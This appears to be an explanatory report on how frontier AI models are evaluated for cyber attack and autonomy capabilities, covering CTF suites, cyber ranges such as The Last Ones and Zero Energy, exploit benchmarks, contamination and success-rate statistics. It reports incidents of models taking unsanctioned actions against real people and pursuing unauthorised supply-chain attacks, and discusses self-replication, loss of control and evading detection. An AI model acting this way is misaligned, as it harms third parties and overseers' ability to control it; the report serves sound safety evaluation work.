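# Testing frontier AI models for cyber attack and autonomy

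## What do these tests measure, and why do cyber and autonomy count as separate threats?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The companies that build these models test them for dangerous abilities before and after release, and so do some governments. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has done this since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on work with more than 30 systems. Two abilities get particular attention: breaking into other people's computer systems, and autonomy, which means working on a long task without a person to guide or check the work. Developers use the results to help decide whether a model has reached a threshold, a level of capability at which their own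 safety rules require stronger safeguards.

The tests have changed a lot since 2023, mostly because models became too capable for the earlier ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes the changes. Testers began by chatting with models, which can show that a model knows how an attack works but not that it can carry one out. AISI then moved to capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), self-contained hacking exercises that a model solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. In early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks; two years later Mythos Preview solved most of the expert-level CTFs. But a CTF tests one skill at a time, so AISI also built cyber ranges, simulated networks of several machines on which a model can attempt a whole attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one of these, a weakly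 defended company network called The Last Ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that by December 2026 two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Success rates from 2024 and 2026 may therefore come from quite different tests, so comparing them requires checking which tests were used.

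### Capability, propensity and uplift

Whether a model is "dangerous" involves several questions that need different experiments. A useful example is GPT-6 Astra and an attack on a company network, because AISI has tested more than one aspect of it.

Whether Astra can break into the network is a question of capability. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers set it up to do its best, whether or not it would do the same in ordinary use. On Zero Energy, AISI switched off the model's safeguards and told it to take administrative control of the research part of the network. The journalist Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs; an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. A configuration error gave the model more access at the start than AISI had intended, so the result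 is somewhat less impressive than it sounds. Still, Astra clearly can break into this network from that starting point.

Propensity is how often a model does something unprompted. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a system tends to do from what it can do, which is its capability. To measure propensity, testers give the model some other task, include an opportunity for misconduct and count how often the model takes it. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on.) The Zero Energy score could not have predicted this result. *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark that gives models dangerous tools and puts them under pressure, found that general capability and the propensity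 for unsafe behaviour were largely decoupled, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes uplift studies as systematic comparisons between people who have access to a model and people who have some baseline, such as the internet alone. For the network attack, researchers could recruit 20 people with modest technical skill, give ten of them Astra and ten a search engine, and count how many in each group break in. If seven succeed with the model and two without, the uplift is 50 percentage points. AISI did not measure uplift for Zero Energy, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

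The uplift study is still needed alongside the capability result, because a novice may fail even with a model that can carry out the whole attack alone. The novice has to get past the safeguards that AISI switched off, set up the software that lets the model act, and gain a foothold in a real network. Those obstacles may be shrinking. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* observes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now writes and runs scripts on demand, though some non-technical users still find it daunting to install. An expert who could already break in might gain mostly speed. A model that gets stuck halfway on its own may also greatly help a person who can get it past that point, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this as one reason cyber tests can understate real risk.

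Most headline results in cyber and autonomy are capability results, which show what harm is possible. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) argues that judging how likely a system is to use its abilities harmfully also requires assessing its propensities.

### One test from start to finish

Cyber and autonomy tests mostly examine agents, which are models run in a loop with tools so that they can act, see the result and act again. The steps of such a test are easiest to follow in a CTF. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's suite of 71 CTFs and the institute's wider method.

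Each task has a target with a weakness, a flag that only a successful attack will expose, and a short instruction to the model. The tasks cover common areas of offensive security, such as websites, cryptography and the analysis of compiled programs.

The testers put the target and the agent's own machine in a sandbox, an isolated environment that they can wipe and rebuild for each attempt. Isolation stops the model from looking up a published solution and protects people outside the test. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents had taken sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI disabled internet access for the Zero Energy runs later that year.

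A language model only reads and writes text, so it needs a scaffold to connect it to the sandbox. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. AISI uses a simple type called ReAct. The model writes some reasoning and a command, the scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the transcript, and the model reads the transcript and writes the next command. The tools typically include a command line and Python, and for the ranges AISI adds Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing software. When the transcript grows too long for the model to read at once, the model writes a summary to replace the earlier part. In the main experiment McFadyen and colleagues ran, on tasks outside cyber, this happened at 130,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

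A token budget stops the loop by capping how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, including its private reasoning. For these CTFs, the cap is 50 million tokens. The model rereads the transcript at every turn, so with a 100,000-token transcript, each further command uses at least another 100,000 tokens, and the full budget allows about 500 commands. The tokens are not especially expensive. According to figures in Help Net Security, a median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, which works out to roughly $2.30 per million.

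The attempt ends when the model submits the right flag or exhausts its budget. A wrong submission returns only a notice that the task is unfinished, with no hint about how close the model is. The grader is a small program that checks the string, and the main advantage of the CTF format is that scoring requires no judgement. However, a model that did nine-tenths of the work scores the same zero as one that did nothing. For longer exercises, AISI therefore counts milestones. Where a task has no single correct string, as with a written laboratory plan, testers use human experts or a second model with a marking scheme.

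These tests measure the model together with its set-up. Getting a model to show its full ability in a test is called elicitation. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, lists the usual methods: better instructions, different settings, extra training, a better scaffold and ways around the safeguards. If testers do this badly, the score is too low.

Then they run the whole thing again, because the same model on the same task makes different choices each time. AISI ran each CTF five times per model in the data that McFadyen and colleagues use. The success rate per attempt, p, is the share of attempts that succeed. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance p, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

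$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.3, five attempts give at least one success 83% of the time, and ten give 97%. These higher figures matter for an attacker who can keep trying and will know when an attempt has worked, whereas someone who wants a dependable assistant should look at p.

The formula is easy to misuse, partly because p is only an estimate. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so the natural estimate is 0.3, but a standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) runs from about 11% to 60%. With those values, the formula gives a chance of success within five attempts of anywhere from 44% to 99%. Five failures in a row also don't show that a task is beyond a model, because a model with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

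The formula has to be applied to each task separately, not to an average over many tasks. If a model always solves half the tasks in a suite and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50%. The formula would then give a 97% chance of success in five attempts, even though extra attempts wouldn't change the result on any task. The formula also assumes that a failed attempt doesn't affect later ones, which is true in a sandbox that testers rebuild every time. On a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

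### Two threat models

A threat model describes who causes harm, to whom, and how. For cyber, the harm is an intrusion into someone else's systems, and in the standard version a person directs it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says developers increasingly report that attackers, some linked to states, use their models to support cyber operations. The report treats the models' contribution as less certain, since a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection.

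In the second version of the threat, nobody directs the attack. Until recently this was mostly hypothetical. In August 2026 the chief technology officer of the NCSC (the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency) issued a statement about recent incidents in which frontier models had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet. Two months later AISI published an inquiry into why, in its own incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack.

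The autonomy threat is a loss of human control over a model, which can happen without the model breaking into anything. A model might act unsupervised for long periods, so that its mistakes or unwanted aims cause damage before anyone checks. It might copy itself onto other computers, so that switching off the original no longer stops it. Or models might speed up AI research until the people in charge can't follow or check the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes part of this last problem as already under way, since developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, and human operators may struggle to verify the results.

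People disagree about how seriously to take the risk of models copying themselves, and the difference between capability (what a model can do) and propensity (what it tends to do) matters a good deal here. RepliBench, AISI's benchmark for self-replication, tests the component skills, such as obtaining computing power. AISI found that models were improving at several of these skills, though only in controlled and simplified environments. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, reported no evidence of any model attempting to replicate spontaneously. That is reassuring about the models of 2025, but it is weaker evidence about later ones, given what happened in the cyber tests of 2026.

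One good reason to separate the two threats is that they call for different remedies. A developer can counter a malicious customer by training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious requests and closing accounts. These measures help little when the customer is innocent and the model itself is the problem. The developer then has to limit what the model can access, monitor what it does and be able to stop it. The official categories reflect this difference. In 2024 AISI listed cyber attacks under "misuse", alongside chemical and biological weapons, and put autonomous systems in a separate category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also separates cybersecurity from AI self-improvement. The incidents of 2026 fit these categories poorly, because a model that attacks a third party's system on its own initiative belongs in both.

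Autonomy also contributes to the other threats. A real intrusion can take dozens of steps, and if the model needs help at each one, the attacker must be skilled and stay involved throughout. If the model can manage the sequence alone, one person of middling ability can start many attacks and leave them running. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures the length of cyber tasks by the time an expert would need. By that measure, the tasks that models could complete without human direction grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. That increase reflects persistence at least as much as hacking skill. The report also finds agents taking over parts of biological design, such as retrieving DNA sequences from databases when given a general instruction, although in 2025 they still struggled to complete a design from end to end.

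Autonomy can also depend on cyber skill. A model would need computers to run copies of itself, and breaking into other people's machines is one way to get them. When a new model scores higher on both cyber and autonomy, part of each rise may come from the same improvement in its ability to work for long periods and correct its own errors, so it would be a mistake to count the two scores as independent warnings.

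## How are single hacking skills tested?

Capture-the-flag grading is reliable because nobody can guess the flag, so a model that submits the right one has almost certainly reached the place where the testers hid it. This helps because language models can describe in fluent detail an attack that would never work. But the check covers only the result, so a model gets full marks even if it finds an easier way in than the task's designer intended or remembers the solution from its training data.

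In the GPT-5.5 system card (the safety report published with the model), OpenAI sorts its CTFs by skill into attacks on websites, attacks on running programs, cryptography, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code) and a miscellaneous group. OpenAI took the challenges from publicly available ones, and an in-house expert sorted them by whether they required high-school, college or professional knowledge. Challenges at the two harder levels need at least two exploitation steps in a row, so they don't test a skill entirely in isolation. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. GPT-5.5 scored at or near the maximum, but the measure is generous, since a model that succeeds on one try in five would score about 93%.

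### AISI's expert tasks

AISI's headline figure is the average success rate per attempt, which is a stricter measure. Its suite had 95 tasks by the time it tested GPT-5.5, more than the 71 that McFadyen and colleagues used. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists the four difficulty tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped build the advanced tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Those tasks cover reverse engineering, exploiting several kinds of memory flaw, attacking cryptography and unpacking disguised malware. The suite as a whole also covers web exploitation and vulnerability research, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

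The budget per attempt is 50 million tokens on the two upper tiers and 2.5 million on the two lower tiers. On the lower tiers, models older than GPT-5 got ten attempts instead of the usual five.

No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. When AISI then tested GPT-5.5, the expert-tier success rates were 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. On the easier tiers, every current frontier model had fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 99% on the practitioner tasks.

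The gap of 2.8 points between the top two models is well within the margin of error, which is large. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI gives AISI's pre-release result as 66.7% ± 15.9 points per attempt, and 90.5% ± 12.9 points for at least one success in five. (For GPT-5.4 the per-attempt margin was 19.2 points.) These numbers fit a set of just 21 expert tasks. Nineteen out of 21 is 90.5%, and the usual 95% margin for that proportion is

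$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.905 \times 0.095}{21 - 1}} \approx 0.129$$

which matches the published 12.9 points. The count of 21 is an inference, but if it is right, five attempts at each task make 105 attempts, and GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 75 successes to 72. Mythos Preview's score should have a margin of roughly the same size, because it faced the same small set. Running more attempts wouldn't narrow these margins much, since most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite.

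By the same arithmetic, the drop in Mythos Preview's score from 73% to 68.6% doesn't need a special explanation. On 105 attempts, it amounts to about five successes, and GPT-5.5's score rose by about as much, from the 66.7% in OpenAI's system card to the 71.4% that AISI published. Neither The Decoder nor Digital Watch explains the drop. AISI may have changed some tasks or run them again. It also got access to a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model), but that is a poor explanation for a lower score, because AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports stronger cyber results for the newer version.

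### Writing an exploit for a known flaw

The second kind of test measures whether a model can write an exploit for a flaw that someone has already found. An exploit is a working program or input that uses a flaw to do something the system's owner never allowed, and writing one is a different skill from spotting the flaw. Most of these tests use flaws that the software's maker has already fixed. They still resemble real attacks, because once a fix is public, an attacker can study it to learn what was wrong and then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update.

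Scores on two older benchmarks have risen quickly. Cybench, from 2024, has 40 professional-level CTFs from four competitions. CyberGym has 1,507 past vulnerabilities, and for each one the model must write an input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired version. By June 2026, Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated both, meaning that its scores were about as high as the tests allow. Epoch AI treats 95% as full marks on CyberGym because about 5% of the vulnerabilities have descriptions too vague to work from. It suspects that even 95% is too high, because the instructions don't make clear that only the given vulnerability counts.

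A deeper problem with CyberGym is that a crash is far short of a full attack. Crashing a program can interrupt a service, but controlling the program means making it run code of the attacker's choosing, and getting from a crash to that point is most of the work. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) was designed to measure this gap. It has 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, with V8's normal protections switched on. The model gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the official fix, but no example of an attack.

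ExploitBench gives credit for 16 separate abilities in five tiers. The model first has to reach the flawed code, then trigger the flaw, then gain some control inside the engine's own protective enclosure. After that it has to reach memory outside the enclosure, and finally take over the program and run its own code. The grader ignores whatever the model says about its progress. It tests each ability directly, using random values that change between rounds, and the model must pass all three rounds. Lee and Brumley gave each model three attempts of up to 300 turns per vulnerability and counted the best result. For five of the nine models, the number of vulnerabilities (out of 41) on which each reached a given stage was:

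| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the enclosure | Memory outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 4.7 reached about two-thirds of Mythos Preview's level at triggering the flaw, but it had no successes at running code, compared with 18 for Mythos Preview. A test that stopped at triggering the flaw would have understated this gap. Mythos Preview was fairly consistent, typically succeeding in two of the three attempts on the vulnerabilities it could exploit at all, at an average cost of about $204 per attempt. GPT-5.5 got one full exploit when it ran in OpenAI's own coding software instead of the benchmark's scaffold, so the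 zero in its row depends a little on the set-up.

Lee and Brumley's preprint came out in May 2026, and by September the benchmark was too easy to measure the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100% for Astra, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each of the 41 vulnerabilities and awarded full marks if it ran its own code in any of them, so Astra could have failed many individual attempts. OpenAI also used its own infrastructure and two more attempts per vulnerability than Lee and Brumley did, so Astra's 41 isn't strictly comparable with Mythos Preview's 18, though these differences seem unlikely to account for most of the gap. The benchmark also covers only V8, which is one part of a browser, and OpenAI points out that an attacker would have further defences to get through in a full production browser.

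### Contamination

OpenAI also questions the 100% score, saying contamination may have inflated it. A test is contaminated when its questions or answers were in the model's training data, so the model could answer correctly from memory. All 41 vulnerabilities are public, and according to The Decoder, the benchmark's researchers had acknowledged that models could in theory draw on training data.

OpenAI reports that on one task, Astra was given a description of a vulnerability and its fix but failed to produce a working exploit. It then recalled a different vulnerability in V8, planned an attack on that one, and got its code to run. The grader gave full credit because code had run. Random values protect against faked results, but not against real results obtained through the wrong vulnerability. OpenAI also ran Astra on a larger exploit-writing benchmark, with 869 challenges, in which a second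 AI agent checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. This makes the score depend on a judgement, which the flag was meant to make unnecessary.

An exploit can work on a machine that nobody has updated whether the model remembered it or reasoned it out, so a contaminated score can still reflect a real danger. But the score can't support predictions about how the model would handle flaws it has never seen, which matter most for well-maintained systems.

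OpenAI therefore built a second set, called ExploitBench – Internal Port (June–August 2026), from vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, the point where its training data ends. The set contains 20 high-severity flaws in V8, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra managed to run its own code much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer output tokens. During the test it also discovered two zero-days, flaws that the maintainers didn't know about, and used them in its attacks. The zero-days are better evidence of skill than the perfect score, because Astra can hardly have memorised flaws that nobody had reported.

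The set is still small and covers a single piece of software, and the company that built it also built the model. It will also become less useful, since the flaws are now public and later models may train on them. The other remedy is to write the tasks privately. SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering benchmark, has 262 tasks based on 19 programs that its designers developed privately. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, against 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So memory of published solutions can't fully explain why the scores are near the top.

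### What a near-perfect score leaves open

OpenAI has retired its internal CTFs and CVE-Bench, a set of attacks on web applications, because models had saturated them. AISI's suite was in a similar position by May 2026. It had only six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. With just 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI keeps the token budget that low partly because success rates without the cap are too high to calculate a time horizon (the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate).

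This is a little hard to reconcile with scores of around 70% on the expert tier, where the budget was 20 times larger. If both results come from the same pool of tasks, the tasks the models still failed weren't the ones that take people longest.

When the best models failed beginner tasks, testers could reasonably conclude that a serious attack was beyond them. A near-perfect score shows only that a model can do at least this much, not whether it can do slightly more or vastly more. With few tasks, even that minimum is uncertain. If the six long tasks are a random sample of similar ones, a model that could reliably solve only 61% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of solving all six.

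A saturated test also hides differences between models. Some people argued that GPT-5.5 was as capable as Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI attributes partly to benchmarks on which both were already close to the maximum score. Some testers had also used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which was not yet saturated in May, the two models' scores were far apart. A test can remain useful for comparing weaker models after the strongest ones have saturated it. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used ExploitBench to compare Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with other models (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

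Harder targets can keep CTF-style tests useful for longer. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 CTF-style challenges, and all but one rely on a zero-day, so models have no published solution to remember for those. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. A test like this can still separate strong models, but it takes a lot of work to build and is hard for outsiders to check, because OpenAI is withholding the details while the maintainers fix the flaws.

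Harder puzzles still test each skill in isolation. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, said that public cyber benchmarks were already "totally saturated" and "useless" by late 2025. He sells a rival form of testing, which is a reason to treat his claim with some caution. But evaluators with less commercial interest support his complaint that these tests cover only the basics and don't show what a model could do in a real environment. GPT-5.5 solved all of Irregular's single-skill challenges at least once, yet its average success rate on the firm's longer attack scenarios was only 26%. Tests on whole networks could also still separate models after their single-task scores had bunched together at the top. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol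 failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6 Astra solved.

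## How are whole cyber attacks tested?

An intrusion into a company's network often begins on one unimportant machine and ends with control of something valuable elsewhere. To get there, the attacker has to explore the network, obtain more powerful accounts and move from machine to machine, and each step depends on what the last one found. A set of CTFs can't test this, because every exercise starts afresh. AISI built its own networks for this reason and because CTFs gave a poor picture of the monitoring that real defenders use, as Ghanem explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025).

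The designers of such a network have to decide whether to plant a route for the attacker. If they do, they know that a solution exists and can measure how far along it a model got, but the model benefits from weaknesses they deliberately connected. Without a planted route, a success is better evidence of what a model could do on real networks, where nobody has arranged the weaknesses to connect. But a failure is harder to interpret, because there may have been no way in.

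### Ranges with a planted route

AISI describes its early ranges as expert-built networks in which machines, services and vulnerabilities form an attack chain with a fixed order of steps. The model starts with access to the network, so the test does not cover gaining it.

The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them all. AISI gives each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt and counts how many steps it completes.

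When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished and averaged 16 steps. The gap in averages comes largely from the three complete runs, in which Mythos Preview got past the obstacles that stopped every other model. Those runs account for 96 of the about 220 steps it completed in total, so the other seven averaged roughly 18. When Mythos Preview failed, it therefore got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 did in a typical attempt.

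AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, tests a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery. Mythos Preview could not complete it, but this is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment because the model got stuck in the range's ordinary office IT.

A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, which made it the first model to complete both ranges. With so few attempts, luck could explain a good part of the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones. Even so, AISI concludes that its estimate of what the best systems can do can change noticeably with later versions of the same model.

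GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. It did so in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch's summary of AISI's original report, and in 3 of 10 according to the results AISI published in May. On either count, two companies had models that could sometimes carry out a 32-step attack without help.

AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, at least where someone had already gained access. The range had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms.

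AISI does not offer The Last Ones as a public benchmark, so outsiders can't simply run it. In June, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), from Fudan University in China, published an open alternative, *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, which divides an attack into two parts and tests them separately. In one, the agent attacks 15 real web applications that contain 110 vulnerabilities in total. Some are public, some were undisclosed, and the researchers inserted others. In the other, the agent starts from an entry point and tries to spread through one of eight company-like networks, which together have 156 internal machines. The networks include services with no vulnerability, and the agent can reach some machines only through others. An automatic checker looks for evidence in the running system that an attack worked, so an agent gets no credit for merely claiming success.

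Liu and colleagues tested six systems, each a model with a scaffold, using the same prompts and step limit for each. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks.

The researchers also varied how much they told the agent. For a web application, they might give it only the address, add a list of the vulnerable pages, or also include the type of flaw on each page. For a network, the extra information was a map, and then details of specific known flaws. With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's scores rose to 33.0% on the web tasks and 46.3% on the network tasks. The web score doubled, so the agent could exploit many flaws that it had failed to find by itself. But it still failed two-thirds of the web tasks, so finding the flaws was not the only difficulty.

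Some of the networks also had defences, including antivirus software, decoy machines that exist only to catch intruders, and a monitoring operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour. The agents adapted their attacks to get past protective software on individual machines, an ability that can't be tested on an undefended range. But they also set off the decoys and left signs that a defender could have noticed. Their results varied from run to run, and they often failed when an attack needed several steps in a row. Liu and colleagues concluded that these systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. That seems right for GPT-5.5 and the other systems they tested, but it may not be true of the models that came out later in 2026.

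During the tests, the agents found real vulnerabilities beyond the flaws planted or selected for the benchmark, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. Because the benchmark is open, other researchers can check and repeat the results, but contamination is also more likely.

### Scenarios with branching paths

In a range with one fixed chain of steps, the model mostly has to keep working through them. Real attackers also have to choose between several routes and give up on those that lead nowhere. Irregular, the security firm that helped AISI build some of its CTFs, designed the benchmark *CyScenarioBench* around these choices. It uses attack trees, diagrams of the different ways an attacker could reach a goal.

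Suppose the goal is to read a company's payroll files. One branch of the tree might go through an employee's account, which requires first getting the employee's password. Another might go through the server that stores the files, which requires access to a part of the network that ordinary machines can't contact. Each point in the tree lists what the attacker must already have and what the attacker needs to be able to do. Evaluators can use these lists to record why a model failed. If it spends hours on a branch whose conditions it can't meet, they can record that it chose a bad route, which is a different failure from lacking technical skill.

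The company Irregular tests models at three levels. The smallest test covers a single task, such as adjusting a piece of attack code. The next covers one branch of an attack tree, where the model has to plan several steps and keep track of what it has done. The largest is a full campaign with several possible routes, incomplete information and obstacles.

To build a scenario, Irregular studies a real cyber incident and works out what decisions the attackers made and what constrained them. It turns this analysis into an attack tree, then builds a new environment with similar features. The environments can include defensive monitoring that responds to the model's actions. Some contain simulated employees, who differ in how easily an attacker can deceive them, and recordings of simulated meetings that the model has to search for useful information. AISI's early ranges had no such defences, and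 a purely technical range wouldn't test deception.

Irregular keeps the scenarios private to avoid contamination. It acknowledges that its simulated organisations remain artificial, that its methods for measuring how errors build up over a long attack are crude, and that the benchmark does not yet properly cover several models working as a team. Irregular also argues that a model which can manage a whole attack could guide a person with little skill through one. That is plausible, but testing the model by itself doesn't measure how much it would help such a person.

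In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the firm compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on CyScenarioBench and two other suites. The Atomic Challenges are small, well-defined tasks that test one skill each. FrontierCyber consists of attacks on real products, sorted by how hard Irregular predicted they would be. The success rates were:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, average | 27% | 59% |
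| Atomic: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| FrontierCyber: Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber: Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber: Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber: Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra's average on the scenarios was more than double Sol's. Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. GPT-5.5 had averaged 26% on Irregular's scenarios earlier in the year. If the scenarios stayed the same, Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5, and nearly all the progress came with Astra.

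On two of the three groups of Atomic Challenges, the models scored too close to full marks to show a large difference. The evasion group left plenty of room to improve, but Astra scored about the same as Sol. Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once, and since it had a perfect record in the other two groups, the two it never solved must be about evasion. The suite has presumably changed since GPT-5.5 solved all of Irregular's single-skill challenges at least once. At least on this small number of tasks, Astra is much better than Sol at breaking into things but no better at staying hidden. That matters for a whole attack, because defenders who notice an intruder early may be able to stop it.

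Irregular worked with OpenAI on this assessment, and outsiders can't check the scenarios because they are private. The comparison between the two models is probably more reliable than either score alone, because an unrealistically easy scenario would tend to raise both scores.

### Attacks on real products

FrontierCyber has 226 challenges, each of which gives the model a security goal to achieve against current, off-the-shelf software or hardware. The model may have to discover a zero-day, or it may be able to use a known flaw in a product that someone has set up realistically. Success has to be verifiable, as with a CTF, but nobody has planted a route to the goal or prepared a solution.

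Astra solved 86 of the challenges, or 38%, and Sol solved 34, or 15%. Irregular used the same snapshot of the benchmark for both models. This matters in a test on live products because manufacturers keep fixing flaws, so a challenge may get harder from one month to the next. Irregular also found that Astra's successful runs would have cost substantially less than Sol's at the same price per token.

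The predicted difficulty levels don't fit the results very well. Sol did slightly better as the predicted difficulty rose, and Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. Up to the Hard level, what makes a product look hard to Irregular's experts doesn't seem to be quite what makes it hard for a model. The overall totals are therefore more useful than saying that Astra has "reached" a particular level.

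Neither model, however, solved any Elite challenges. Irregular doesn't state how many there are, but its other figures limit the number. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, Sol solved at most about 17.5% of any group, allowing for rounding. Its total of 34 would then require at least 195 non-Elite challenges, leaving no more than 31 at the Elite level. Solving none of them shows a real limit on what Astra could do in this test, but a modest improvement in the model could be enough to change that result.

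Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One was in a widely used database system, where Astra ran its own code with the same privileges as the database server. The flaw could be reproduced in several release lines, including the latest release. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, so a real attacker would have needed a further exploit to take over the browser. A third affected an up-to-date mobile device and let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them.

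These are more direct evidence of real-world danger than a score on a simulated network, because people use the products. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But a flaw in a database or a phone is usually only one part of an intrusion, so FrontierCyber's realistic targets don't show whether a model could combine such flaws into an attack on a whole organisation.

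### Zero Energy

AISI's Zero Energy range tests a whole attack on a network with no planted route. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, from a secondary source, that the review found no complete route to the goal.

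The range represents a company that does commercially sensitive research. Its three domains, for corporate work, management and research, each have their own accounts and administrators, so an attacker who controls one does not automatically control the others. Help Net Security lists protections that a well-run company might have, including single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that automatically looks for attacks.

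The model starts on a machine that can reach the network, but it has no login details for the company's systems. Its only objective is to take control of the research domain, and it gets no advice on how to do so. To prove success, it must recover a secret belonging to the domain's main administrator account, which works like the flag in a CTF. AISI didn't lay out a route with steps for measuring progress, like the 32 in The Last Ones, so a failed attempt doesn't show how close the model came.

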